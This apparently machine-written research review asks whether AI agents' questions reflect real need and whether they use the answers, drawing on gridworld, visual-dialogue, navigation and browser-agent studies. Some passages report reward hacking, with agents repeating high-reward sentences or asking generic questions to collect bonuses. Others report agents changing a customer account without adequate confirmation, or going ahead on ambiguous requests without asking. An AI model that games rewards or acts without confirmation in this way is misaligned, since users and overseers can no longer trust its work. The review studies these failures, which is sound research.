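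Murphy and colleagues give nearly this explanation, but they write that the agent lost reward in training for asking about absent objects. Their list of rewards shows 0 for those questions and a loss only for syntax errors. The discrepancy matters little for the incentive, because this kind of training depends on the difference in reward between questions, and a question about an absent object earned 0.2 less than a question about the goal either way.

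The bonus may not have been strong enough to produce the habit by itself. When training maximises reward plus a weighted variety term, the best policy gives each question a probability proportional to exp(reward / weight on variety). With the published weights, a valid question is worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 more than an undefined one. If nothing else distinguished them, a question about the goal should therefore have ended up only exp(0.05 / 0.2), or about 1.3, times as likely as a question about a door that wasn't there. The exact figure depends on how the program computed variety, but this is a small effect to explain a habit that accounted for most of the agent's questions.

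The rest may have come from the reward for reaching the goal, which had four times the weight. If knowing the goal's direction got the agent there sooner, that term would have favoured questions about the goal because they were useful. If the answers made no difference, the term would have favoured no question on average. But it was large and positive after every success, so it reinforced whatever the agent had happened to ask, and a habit could have formed by chance. Training a few agents without the bonus would show how much of the fixation the bonus caused.

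Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a bonus to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus equals the difference in some "potential" between the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches. Bonuses without this form may make a worse policy optimal, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to them. If the potential measured what the agent knew, a question that taught it nothing would earn no bonus. But the agent could collect the oracle's bonus at every step, so asking about the goal for 40 steps would earn 8 points, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. The action policy received none of this bonus, so lingering in the rooms would not have increased its reward.

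Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Asking for Knowledge*, tried a bonus closer to the safe kind. Their agent also moved through a gridworld, but each question took the place of a move, and the source it consulted answered irrelevant questions as readily as relevant ones. The agent earned a bonus only when a reply added a new fact related to its task. Across five tasks, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with the full design and 74.1% without the bonus. It also repeated few questions. On three two-part tasks, useful questions made up 77–99% of the questions it asked, counting each useful question only once. By that measure, an agent that asked one useful question 20 times would score 5%.

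A simpler agent in the same study, which could ask questions but had neither the bonus nor the other aids, learned to stop asking. Agents may therefore need some reward for asking when the benefit of an answer arrives many steps later. The bonus rewarded only new facts, but in a text-based cooking game with many more things to ask about, Liu and colleagues found that the agent sometimes kept asking different questions to collect it. On the hardest cooking task, the agent earned more reward during training but never completed the task.

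More recent agents have similar habits. *VAGEN* (2025) describes agents rewarded for reasoning correctly about the images they see. Some learned to repeat sentences that had earned a high reward, even in states where those sentences were wrong, so the designers deducted 0.1 for reasoning that was both repetitive and inaccurate. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a corresponding risk for agents rewarded for gaining information, "open-question reward hacking", in which a model asks generic questions because long replies earn reward.

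If an agent asks questions because the answers are useful, its questions should change when the answers get worse. *DialFRED* (2022) reports such a change in a program that learned to ask questions on behalf of a simulated household robot. When the oracle answered only half of the questions about where objects were, the program asked 28% fewer of them and 81% more questions about directions. Murphy and colleagues do not report whether their agent's questions changed when the answers it received became random. If it kept asking about the goal at the same rate, that would be further evidence that it asked out of habit.

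### Scores with true and random answers

Murphy and colleagues compared the asking agent with a baseline that had the same kind of vision network and memory but no questions. They also built a variant using FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), a technique in which one input adjusts how a network processes another. In this variant, the question and reply rescale and shift the signals inside the vision network instead of going straight to the action policy. They tested both asking agents with a truthful oracle and with one that replied at random. The scores are average rewards over seven random seeds, with standard deviations:

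| Agent | Training rooms | Test rooms | Test rooms, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no questions | 0.737 ± 0.114 | 0.202 ± 0.239 | not applicable |
| Asking agent | 0.803 ± 0.011 | 0.711 ± 0.135 | 0.565 ± 0.207 |
| FiLM variant | 0.770 ± 0.067 | 0.504 ± 0.277 | 0.258 ± 0.331 |

Murphy and colleagues concluded from the drop under random answers that the agents were, to some extent, taking in what the oracle told them. But the asking agent also did much better than the baseline when the oracle told it nothing. The share of its advantage that survived is

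(0.565 − 0.202) / (0.711 − 0.202) = 0.363 / 0.509 ≈ 71%

For the FiLM variant it is

(0.258 − 0.202) / (0.504 − 0.202) = 0.056 / 0.302 ≈ 19%

At face value, true answers account for less than a third of the asking agent's gain and most of the FiLM variant's. The FiLM variant also performed worse than the asking agent, even when the answers were true. Because the answers alter its vision, random ones may have made it see the rooms less clearly, so its large drop may not mean that it understood the answers better.

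These percentages are very imprecise because the scores varied greatly between seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, such as the layouts the agent encounters. A single run that scored 0 instead of 0.8 would lower an average of seven by 0.11, and the asking agent's average scores with true and random answers differ by only 0.15. Shifting only its random-answer score by up to one standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of seven) in either direction puts the surviving share between 56% and 87%, compared with the original 71%. The same shift for the FiLM variant gives a range from −23% to 60%.

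Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, estimates how often gaps this large would arise by chance. If it made no difference whether the answers were true or random, a gap as large as the one observed between them would appear about 15% of the time, or about 16% for the FiLM variant. If the asking agent with random answers and the baseline performed equally well on average, a gap as large as theirs would appear only about 1% of the time. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that something about the asking agent helped than to the claim that the truth of the answers helped.

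Seven seeds is a small number for such comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found that the groups' averages differed significantly. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the effect size and the spread of the scores. If the true difference were 0.146 and the spread were the same as here, the usual formula gives about 23 seeds per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. *Position* (2024), a study of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 seeds before trusting confidence intervals.

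The agents also kept learning in the test rooms, and more seeds would not fix that problem. Murphy and colleagues let the learning continue because they wanted to know how well the agents adapted to a harder world. But this gave an agent facing a random oracle time to learn that the replies were worthless and to rely on its vision instead. The score of 0.565 therefore reflects both how much the agent depended on answers when it arrived and how well it learned to do without them. With its weights frozen, its score might have dropped much further.

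### What could account for the result

Murphy and colleagues could not rule out that the agent used answers some time after receiving them. This delay might explain why the agent seemed to ignore replies in the dialogues. It cannot explain why so much of the advantage remained when the answers were random, because randomizing them should have removed any benefit the agent got from their being true, whether it used them immediately or later.

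The surviving advantage could come from the way asking questions trained the agent. To earn the bonus with a question about a door, the agent had to register the door's colour, and the resulting adjustments changed the same vision network that guided its moves. Murphy and colleagues had predicted that an agent forced to put its knowledge into words would generalise better, beyond the benefit of what it learned from the oracle. The fixation is some evidence against this explanation, since the agent can earn the bonus by asking about the green goal without looking at anything. But early in training, before the habit formed, it may have asked about doors often enough to matter.

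The asking agent's results may also have more ordinary explanations, none of which would make its questions more faithful. It had a larger network, and its action policy could use the question policy's internal state as an extra summary of the scene. Its learning rate was half the baseline's because the researchers tuned each agent separately, and the lower rate may have helped it retain what it had learned when it moved to new rooms. Random replies might also have helped occasionally by breaking the agent out of a loop.

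The baseline's low average and large spread probably mean that a few runs learned the four rooms and most did not. If so, the comparison partly measures how often each design begins to learn at all, and a small advantage in early exploration could look like a large advantage in skill.

### Flipping one answer at a time

Replacing all the answers at once cannot show which ones the agent used or when. Flipping one answer at a time, with the trained agent's weights frozen, would test this more precisely.

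*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated physics puzzles. Its software saves the complete state of a simulation and can restart from that point repeatedly, so the runs have the same past and differ only in what the researcher changes. For the rooms, the saved state would include the layout, the doors, and the agent's position, heading, and memory.

The agent tends to repeat its questions, so if the oracle falsely denies once that the goal is south, a true reply can correct the error one step later. A small effect from a single false reply might therefore mean that the agent ignores answers, or that it gives weight to the most recent one. A second set of runs that keeps the reply false for five or ten steps would distinguish these two explanations.

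Detecting delayed use takes a further step. If a flipped answer changes the first move, the two copies then stand in different places and see different things, so later differences between them are weak evidence about memory. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) address a similar problem in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They split the effect of one changed action into a part that passes through everyone's later decisions and a part that passes through changes in the surroundings. In a simulated treatment for sepsis, a clinician followed an AI's recommendation and the treatment failed. Overriding the recommendation would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

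In the rooms, the researcher can use a simpler version and make both copies take the same next few moves. The copies then have the same view from the same tile and differ only in what their memories hold. If the oracle gives both copies the same replies from then on and their routes still diverge, the agent must have stored the flipped answer and used it.

Averaging over all the saved moments could hide the answer's effect on the agent's actions. In one of the physics puzzles, removing a certain ball ruined one solution and made no difference to another, while shrinking a second ball did the reverse. Similarly, in the rooms, an agent that learns the goal is south should turn left if it is facing west and right if it is facing east. If these cases were pooled, the answer would appear to have no effect on which way the agent turns. The researcher should therefore group the moments by heading,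 by whether the goal is in view, and by whether the answer changes the shortest route. An agent that asks because it needs to know should react strongly when the goal is hidden and the answer changes the route, and hardly at all when it can see the goal.

Flips show whether a trained agent uses its answers, but they don't show where the rest of its advantage came from. For that, the researcher would have to train new agents that ask questions and earn the bonus but hear only random replies from the start. The explanations predict different results:

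| Explanation | Flip changes the next action | Flip changes the route after identical moves | Agent trained on random replies beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses answers at once | yes | not necessarily | no |
| It stores answers for later | not necessarily | yes | no |
| Asking improved its training | no | no | yes |
| The seeds were lucky | no | no | no, given enough seeds |

Based on the scores, more than one explanation may be true. Even if the agents trained on random replies did beat the baseline, the researcher would need to give both the same learning rate and a similar number of weights before attributing the improvement to the questions. Murphy and colleagues considered a more direct remedy, a training term that would tie actions more closely to questions, but dropped it because it took too long to compute.

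## Corrupting the answers in visual dialogue and navigation

The gridworld agent kept most of its advantage when its answers were random. Some programs that converse in ordinary English have lost even less. Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues tested two programs that play a guessing game with photographs in a 2017 workshop paper, *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, and found that the conversation hardly affected the result.

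### A guessing game with photographs

Both programs start with a short caption. The answerer also sees the photograph, and the questioner has ten rounds of questions to work out which photograph it is. After each round, the questioner ranks about 40,000 candidates by how close they are to its prediction. Its score is the percentile rank of the true photograph:

percentile rank = 100 × (candidates ranked below the true photograph / all candidates)

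A perfect guess scores almost 100, and random guessing averages 50. An average of 92.6 means that about 3,000 wrong photographs typically ranked ahead of the right one.

Mironenco and colleagues left the trained programs as they were and damaged one input at a time. They replaced every word of the answers, the questions or the caption with random words, or the photograph's features with random numbers. The average percentile ranks were:

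| Damaged input | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Photograph | 93.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Questions | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| Caption | 50.0 | 52.5 |

They also swapped yes and no in the answers, which lowered performance by less than 0.3 points, although yes-or-no replies make up 45% of the answers in the test data.

The first row explains most of this. With nothing corrupted, the questioner did slightly worse after ten rounds than after one, so the later answers gave it no benefit that replacing them with random words could remove.

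The caption may have made the answers redundant. The last row is some evidence against this, because ten undamaged answers raised the questioner's score by only 2.5 points even though it had no usable caption. But the questioner was never trained on garbled captions, and the caption also influences what it asks, so it may have been asking poor questions.

Garbling the questions did more damage than garbling the answers, which is odd if a question affects the questioner only through the answer it gets. One possible reason is that the answerer gave fluent but irrelevant answers to garbled questions, and these may mislead the questioner more than random words do.

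Percentile rank can also make a loss look smaller than it is. If the true photograph drops from 50th place to 450th, the score falls by only one point. So the answers may have helped the questioner choose among similar photographs without changing the average much. Counting how often the true photograph reached the top ten would reveal this.

### Why the transcripts looked convincing

For one photograph of a man and a child on a snowy slope, the questioner asked ten times whether the man was wearing a hat, and the answerer said yes every time. When Mironenco and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise, the answerer said no every time, but the ranking did not noticeably change. Unlike the direction of the gridworld's green goal, a photograph doesn't change, so the nine repeats were useless.

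The questioner's ranking of the photographs depended mostly on the caption, not the conversation. It ranked one photograph about 9,000th with the caption "his eyes are closed and maybe it is nap time", and about 50th when the researchers changed the caption to "An elephant in a park". Someone reading a less repetitive transcript could easily credit the conversation instead, because the questions are grammatical and concern things that might be in the picture, the answers are mostly sensible, and the questioner then ranks the right photograph above 93% of the others.

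These programs learned by imitating human conversations, not by reinforcement learning. A program trained this way learns to ask what a person might ask at that point, whether or not the answer would help it identify the photograph. Mironenco and colleagues left programs trained by reinforcement learning for later work, so they did not show how an agent behaves when its reward depends on the answers.

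### Navigation without the dialogue

An agent can also navigate without answers if it remembers the building. For *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) collected 2,050 conversations between pairs of people exploring simulated houses built from photographs. One person searched for a room, given a hint such as "the goal room contains a plant". The other saw the same view and the next five steps of the shortest route, and answered questions. The researchers then trained agents to take over the navigation partway through a conversation, and withheld some of the input from some agents.

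In houses where the agents had trained, an agent with vision alone got 5.72 metres closer to the goal, and one with vision and the whole dialogue got 5.92 metres closer. In one set of new houses, the figures were 1.15 and 2.10 metres. The dialogue made a clear difference only when the agent could not rely on its memory of the house.

The questions added little. Giving the agent the latest question as well as the latest answer lowered its progress from 2.05 to 1.83 metres in one set of new houses and raised it from 2.05 to 2.27 metres in another. Many questions had little content, and the researchers classed 22.7% of the walkers' messages as vacuous, such as "Ok, now where?" The partner could see where the walker was, so the walker didn't need to say. These messages could still be faithful, since the walker may really have been lost and ready to follow the reply.

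The agents in that experiment read human dialogue. Roman, Bisk and colleagues (2020), in *RMM*, instead trained programs to produce both sides of the dialogue, combining imitation learning with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards the goal. The navigator asked a question after every four steps, and the guide, which could see the next five steps of the shortest route, replied. In familiar houses, the simplest navigator advanced 20.1 metres when given only the name of the target object, and 15.0 metres when also given the dialogue. In new houses, it advanced 6.8 and 4.6 metres respectively. All four versions of the system did worse with the full dialogue.

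Roman and colleagues suspected that in familiar houses the agents had learned "a different (perhaps search based) strategy" instead of how to use the dialogue. Poor dialogue could also explain the results. In one example, the guide in a comparison system twice told a lost navigator that it was in the goal room. An agent should ignore advice like that, so these results can't distinguish an agent that can't use answers from one that has learned to ignore unreliable ones.

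Roman and colleagues also plotted progress against the number of questions asked, and their main system kept advancing for the first 10 to 15 questions. This doesn't show that the questions helped, because the agent asked at fixed intervals. More questions therefore also meant more steps, and the agent might have advanced as far without asking.

Results like these need a comparison with agents trained without the missing input. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) trained navigation agents with either vision or language replaced by zeros. The task was to follow a single written route, without dialogue. When the agents always moved along the correct route during training, the agent without vision reached the goal in new houses 22.1% of the time, and the agent with both inputs 19.6%. When they moved according to their own choices during training, the agent without vision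 reached it 13.9% of the time, and the agent with both inputs 21.8%. How an agent is trained can therefore determine whether the same design depends on an input.

Retraining an agent with zeros in place of the input avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. But it shows how well an agent can do without the input, not how much the original agent relied on it. Corrupting the original agent's input tests that reliance directly, though it also puts the agent in a situation it was not trained for.

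### A questioner that changed its questions

The household robot's questioner in *DialFRED*, which changed its questions when the oracle became less helpful, learned partly by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point when the robot finished the task, and lost 0.05 for each question and another 0.1 if the oracle could not answer that kind of question. The robot's action policy, which had learned by imitation, stayed fixed. The oracle withheld answers and never gave false ones. The experiment covered each type of question in turn, in rooms that were new to the robot:

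| Answers withheld half the time | Questions per task | Location | Appearance | Direction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% | 14% | 21% | 33.6% |
| Location | 0.66 | 47% | 15% | 38% | 32.2% |
| Appearance | 0.40 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 32.4% |
| Direction | 0.61 | 51% | 45% | 4% | 33.0% |

The reported 28% drop in location questions and 81% rise in direction questions are changes in each type's share of all questions. The questioner also asked fewer questions overall, so the number of location questions per task fell by about 33% and the number of direction questions rose by about 68%.

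In each case, the questioner asked less often for the type of answer that had become unreliable. This suggests that its choice of questions depended on how useful the answers were. The photograph questioner had no incentive to choose questions this way. Other changes in the table are harder to explain. When the oracle withheld answers about appearance, direction questions fell from 21% to 4%, although the oracle still answered all of them. Several mixtures of questions may earn nearly the same reward, so training could settle on any of them. Training the questioner several times with an intact oracle would show how much the mixture varies by chance.

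Task completion fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. This small drop does not mean that the robot ignored the answers, since a robot trained without questions or answers completed only 18.3% of the tasks. The loss was probably small because the oracle still answered half the affected questions and the questioner could ask others. With a questioner that chose at random and so could not adapt this way, completion fell by 2.2 to 2.4 points.

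### Guides that know too much

If a guide can see where the agent is and knows the route, the agent can get a perfect answer by saying "help". Han, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *DialNav* that this gave agents in earlier tests little reason to ask good questions. In their version, the guide knows the house but not the agent's position, and has to work it out from the agent's description of its surroundings.

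In familiar houses, the dialogue raised the navigator's success rate from 18.2% to 27.0%. When the researchers told the guide exactly where the navigator was, the rate rose to 31.4%. These results suggest that the navigator had already conveyed most of the information about its position through its questions.

However, the navigator's own questions seem to have given the guide almost no information about the navigator's location. The guide's guesses were off by an average of 22.6 metres. In a separate test in the same houses, at positions taken from human conversations, choosing a location at random was off by an average of 19.8 metres, while the same type of guide was off by only 11.5 metres when it read questions written by people. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different positions.

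Improving the style of the questions did not help either. Han and colleagues replaced the program that wrote them with a more general one, and a language model's rating of their fluency rose from 4.7 to 9.0 out of 10. The success rate rose only from 27.0% to 27.3%, and the guide's error grew slightly. The questions became more plausible, with no sign that they carried more information.

The navigator's success did depend on the answers. When the researchers removed the earlier training of the program that wrote them, success fell to 11.7%, below the 18.2% that the navigator achieved with no dialogue. Answers can be useful even when the questions are uninformative, because an answer often describes the goal room as well as the way there. That description can help the navigator recognise the room even if the guide has the starting point wrong.

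In new houses, the dialogue lowered success from 15.4% to 13.9%, but it cut the average walk from 20.8 steps to 14.2, a large change in behaviour that the success rate alone would not show. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) have since improved on these scores in *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*. They generated 238,000 training episodes and had the navigator practise on whole journeys, with new answers arriving along the way. Together with a better method for locating the navigator, this raised success to 58.2% in familiar houses and 29.1% in new ones. Some of the earlier weakness therefore came from a shortage of suitable training.

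Researchers still use all-knowing guides, or oracles. *Talk2Escape* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds dialogue to robots that follow written directions. A separate monitor tracks the robot's movements and triggers a question when the robot is going in circles or away from its goal. A language model then writes the question from the robot's camera views, for example "I am stuck at this intersection facing a sofa; which direction should I take?" In the simulated tests, the oracle calculates its hint only from the robot's position, its heading and the location of the goal, so the wording of the question doesn't affect the hint.

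The timing of the question also does not show what the robot knows. To detect that the robot is moving away from the goal, the monitor needs the goal's location, which the robot is supposed to be looking for. A robot that was confidently heading the wrong way would therefore say that it was stuck. The question is accurate in that the robot does need help, but it is not evidence that the process choosing the robot's moves had detected any difficulty.

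Asking for help still improved navigation on 100 simulated routes. The strongest robot succeeded 48.8% of the time without hints and 66.0% with hints triggered by moving away from the goal. Hints every five steps gave 63.0%, and a three-point gap over 100 routes could easily be chance. When either going in circles or moving away could trigger a question, the robot received many more hints but succeeded only 54.0% of the time, which Li and colleagues attribute to the interruptions. The gain from 48.8% to 66.0% suggests that the robot used the hints. Testing it with random directions as hints would show how much it depended on their content.

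### Cutting the link between answer and action

Some recent systems allow a cleaner test because the answers reach the action policy by a known path. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that must find a particular object, such as one chair among several. It can ask what the object looks like, which way to go, and whether an object it has found is the right one. When given directions, it marks the route on its map and gives a bonus to unexplored areas near that route.

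With this bonus turned off, the robot still asked for directions and received them, but they had much less influence on where it went. Its success rate fell from 25.4% to 19.0%, and over 500 episodes a drop this large would arise by chance only about 1–2% of the time. It asked about as many questions as before (4.75 per episode, compared with 4.58), so someone reading the transcripts would be unlikely to notice the difference. The test also avoids giving the controller unfamiliar input, because turning the bonus off leaves it with the same map scores it uses before anyone has given it directions.

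The experiment also compared types of question. Without any dialogue the robot succeeded 11.6% of the time, and one question about the object's appearance raised this to 20.6%. Letting the robot also ask up to three questions about whether it had found the right object lowered the rate to 17.4%, though a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in five. These last questions may be flawed, because the oracle answers yes whenever the target is in view and within three metres. If the target chair and another chair are both in view, a yes could confirm the wrong one.

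Most trained networks have no bonus that researchers can turn off. Corrupting the answers is still a practical way to test these networks, but researchers need controls to interpret the result.

### Controls for a corruption test

If corrupting the answers lowers performance only slightly, researchers can first check whether the agent could get the same information elsewhere. They can withhold the caption or use an unfamiliar house, for example, and then corrupt the answers again. If true answers now help and corrupted ones do not, the answers were redundant before. If neither helps, the agent may be unable to use answers, or the answers may be poor. Testing the agent with answers written by people, or calculated from the true state of the world, would show which explanation is right.

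An agent may also be robust only to the kind of corruption tested. It could learn to ignore random words but still follow a fluent false answer. The yes-or-no swap addresses this possibility in the photograph game, because the false answers were as fluent as the true ones and the score still hardly changed.

A large drop in performance may only mean that the input was unfamiliar. Researchers can test this by comparing how the agent does with a real answer from another episode, which has ordinary wording but the wrong content, and with a true answer in unusual wording. An agent that depends on the content should do badly with the wrong answer and well with the true one. If it does badly with both, unfamiliar wording could account for part of the drop. In the photograph game, a different but well-formed caption moved the elephant's photograph by almost 9,000 places, which is informal evidence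 that the caption's content matters.

Evaluators should also compare the score with that of an agent trained without dialogue. If false answers lower the score to that level, the agent has lost the benefit of the answers. If they lower it well below that level, as poor answers did in DialNav, they are probably misleading the agent, which can happen only if the agent uses what they say.

None of these controls tests the agent's questions, but a researcher can do so by replacing each question with "help" and letting the guide reply as usual. If the replies and the agent's success stay the same, the wording of the questions contributed nothing, even if the agent follows the answers closely.

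## Whether language-model agents ask for what they need and use the reply

Most of the navigation agents asked at fixed intervals or when a separate monitor triggered a question. Agents built on language models usually decide for themselves whether to ask, so researchers can check whether they ask because they need the answer, as well as whether the reply affects what they do.

### Ambiguity that agents recognise but don't ask about

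"Who played Annie?" has no single answer, because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 questions from a public dataset, which classes 575 of them as ambiguous. When the models only had to say whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. In a separate condition, where the models answered the questions, they almost never asked what the user meant. The Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

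Su and Cardie suggest that training is responsible, because it rewards answers that people find helpful and gives models no reason to reveal doubt. They did not test this explanation, and the gap may be smaller than it looks. Several models called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so their success on the ambiguous ones partly reflects a tendency to say "ambiguous". The answering prompt also told the models to answer, and asking a question would not have helped because nobody was there to reply.

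Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found a similar gap in agents whose guesses could do damage. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search shows one reservation but reports two matches. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 36 older agents went ahead without asking in 54% of runs. They did so in 80% of runs when there was only one match and in 20% when the search listed both. Most of the agents could report the second match when the researchers asked about it separately, but most of those still went ahead without asking in at least a quarter of runs.

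The newest models Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, always opened the second record and never went ahead. An older model, gpt-oss-120b, opened it in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort. So the gap depends on the model and on how much it reasons before acting.

This gap concerns questions that agents didn't ask, so it doesn't show that the questions they do ask are unfaithful. But it limits what a reader can infer when a model answers without asking anything. Someone who receives a direct answer will probably assume that the model saw only one reading of the question. That assumption is wrong if the model registered the ambiguity and answered anyway. Alternatively, the model may detect ambiguity only when a prompt calls for it. Then the ambiguity played no part in producing the answer, and the lack of a question isn't misleading.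 Comparing a model's responses to two different prompts can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need evidence about what the network computed while it was answering.

### What agents ask about

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models as computer-use agents, which operate a web browser for a user. Another language model played the user. It received the complete task and a profile, such as a retired person in no hurry, and wrote the request as that person might, often leaving out details. The agent could ask this simulated user up to five questions. Information tasks required finding and comparing things on live websites, and action tasks required steps such as ordering food or sending an email on copies of real sites. The agents also received each task in its original, complete wording.

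Seven of the nine models asked a question in fewer than 5% of the information tasks with rewritten requests. The exceptions were GPT-6 Astra, at 23.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 11.8%. The share of runs with at least one question, for the four models that asked the most questions, was:

| Model | Information, rewritten | Information, complete | Action, rewritten | Action, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
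| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% |

An agent that asks because something is missing should ask less when the request is complete. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often when the request was complete as when it wasn't, which suggests that it asks out of habit. This evidence is weak, though, because the figure for complete requests comes from 8 of 38 tasks, and even a complete instruction can leave some choices to the user.

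On action tasks, all four models asked much more often when the request had been rewritten, but missing details were not the main reason. Some simulated users had asked to review the work before the agent sent or bought anything. Across all nine models, agents asked a question in 78% of those runs, mostly to confirm. They asked in only 16% of the runs where the user had told them to act.

The nine models asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but only 15% of them were about an omitted requirement, compared with 42% of DeepSeek's.

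An agent that asks about a stated requirement may need the answer rather than be asking out of habit. If a user wants to approve the price before an offer goes out, an agent that asks "Shall I send it at $1,800?" is requesting permission, and its next step should depend on the answer. But the agent could also ask as a formality and then send the offer regardless of the reply. Researchers could tell the two apart by answering no and checking whether the agent goes ahead.

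In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. Two of the newest models changed an account 14 times after raising doubts about whether it was the right one. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not have shown which account was right, and none followed an answer that did. The agents were right to doubt, but in those ten cases they seem to have treated getting a reply as enough.

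### Runs with and without a question

Li and colleagues also compared runs of the same task in which a model did and did not ask a question. Completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher in the runs with a question for four models and lower for five. The differences ranged from +0.164 for Kimi K3 to −0.500 for Grok 4.6, though the Grok figure comes from only five tasks.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions, because agents asked more often on tasks that were hard anyway. On information tasks, they asked in 7.5% of runs on tasks where the same model also failed with the original wording, and in 2.9% where it succeeded. Even when agents asked about a missing requirement, the results were mixed. On information tasks, they then met the requirement in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% for the same requirements when the original wording stated them. On action tasks, they met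 it in 14 of 20 cases.

Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to ask at least one question before acting. The agent then asked a question on 100% of rewritten requests, up from 38%, and took 9.5 more steps per run on average. Task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance. On information tasks, the share of requirements that the user had mentioned by the end did not rise either (0.757 before, 0.740 after). The extra questions therefore brought out little missing information, and the flat completion score is weak evidence about how the agent would use an informative reply.

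Tasks on which the extra questions did harm give better evidence that the agent uses replies. On action tasks with complete wording, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 21 of 36 when it could choose whether to ask and on 17 when it had to ask. Five tasks went from success to failure and one went from failure to success; a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. In all five new failures, however, the simulated user had answered with a condition that was not in the task, such as a year for which the site had no data, and the agent followed the condition and submitted nothing. These failures were in effect accidental tests in which false answers changed what the agent did.

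Across the nine models, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs in which the agent asked a question. A bad reply from the simulated user can therefore make a sensible question look useless or harmful. Real people might also have behaved differently from the start. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which 451 people took the place of simulated customers. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

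Unreliable simulated users can also affect whether an agent learns to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a model trained with rewards for informative questions asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries when a capable model played the user in training. The figure was only 46% when a much smaller model played the user. The smaller model's reply matched the user's intention in only one of the eight ambiguous cases checked.

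### A robot that cannot succeed without the answers

In those browser tasks, an agent could often succeed without asking. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task called Ask-to-Act, in which only the user knows the goal. A simulated household robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. The answers come from a language model that has been given the user's choice of object.

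Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small model to choose a robot's actions and questions from images and text. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for completing the task, making progress towards it and asking useful questions. In homes it had not seen, the robot succeeded 89.8% of the time. When the tasks were also new and needed more questions than those in training, it succeeded 65.2% of the time.

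These scores imply that the robot used the answers. If the target is equally likely to be any of n matching objects, a robot that ignores the answers can fetch the right one in at most 1/n of episodes, or half when there are two objects. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained a version that could not ask questions, and it did little better than chance. Asking may have improved the gridworld agent's training, but even a better-trained robot would need the answers to know which of two matching cups somebody wants.

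Some of the answers may not have mattered. In new homes the robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. A version with rewards for intermediate steps but none for useful questions asked 3.8 times as many and succeeded only 34.9% of the time. Flipping one answer at a time, as in the test proposed for the gridworld agent, would show which answers affected the robot's choice.

### Swapping what a tool returns

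Language-model agents also query tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. A researcher can let the agent write its own query, alter the output and see whether the final answer changes. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. For example, when the question was about the current German chancellor, they changed the search results to name a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. When search results contained plausible errors like this, the agents gave the false answer 68.0% of the time on average. They repeated false claims from another model's summary of a document 40.1% of the time, and wrong results from a code-running tool 35.5% of the time.

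The content of the output mattered, as well as whether it arrived. When the search results contained irrelevant substitutions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the average fell to 12.6%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether agents rely on a tool's output even when they can answer without it. They looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The tool's false output still replaced the correct answer 56.4% of the time for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. A faithful question requires an agent both to need the reply and to use it. These agents often used the reply, but it is doubtful that they needed it. However, an agent that can answer correctly may still have good reason to check, and the test does not measure how sure the models were.

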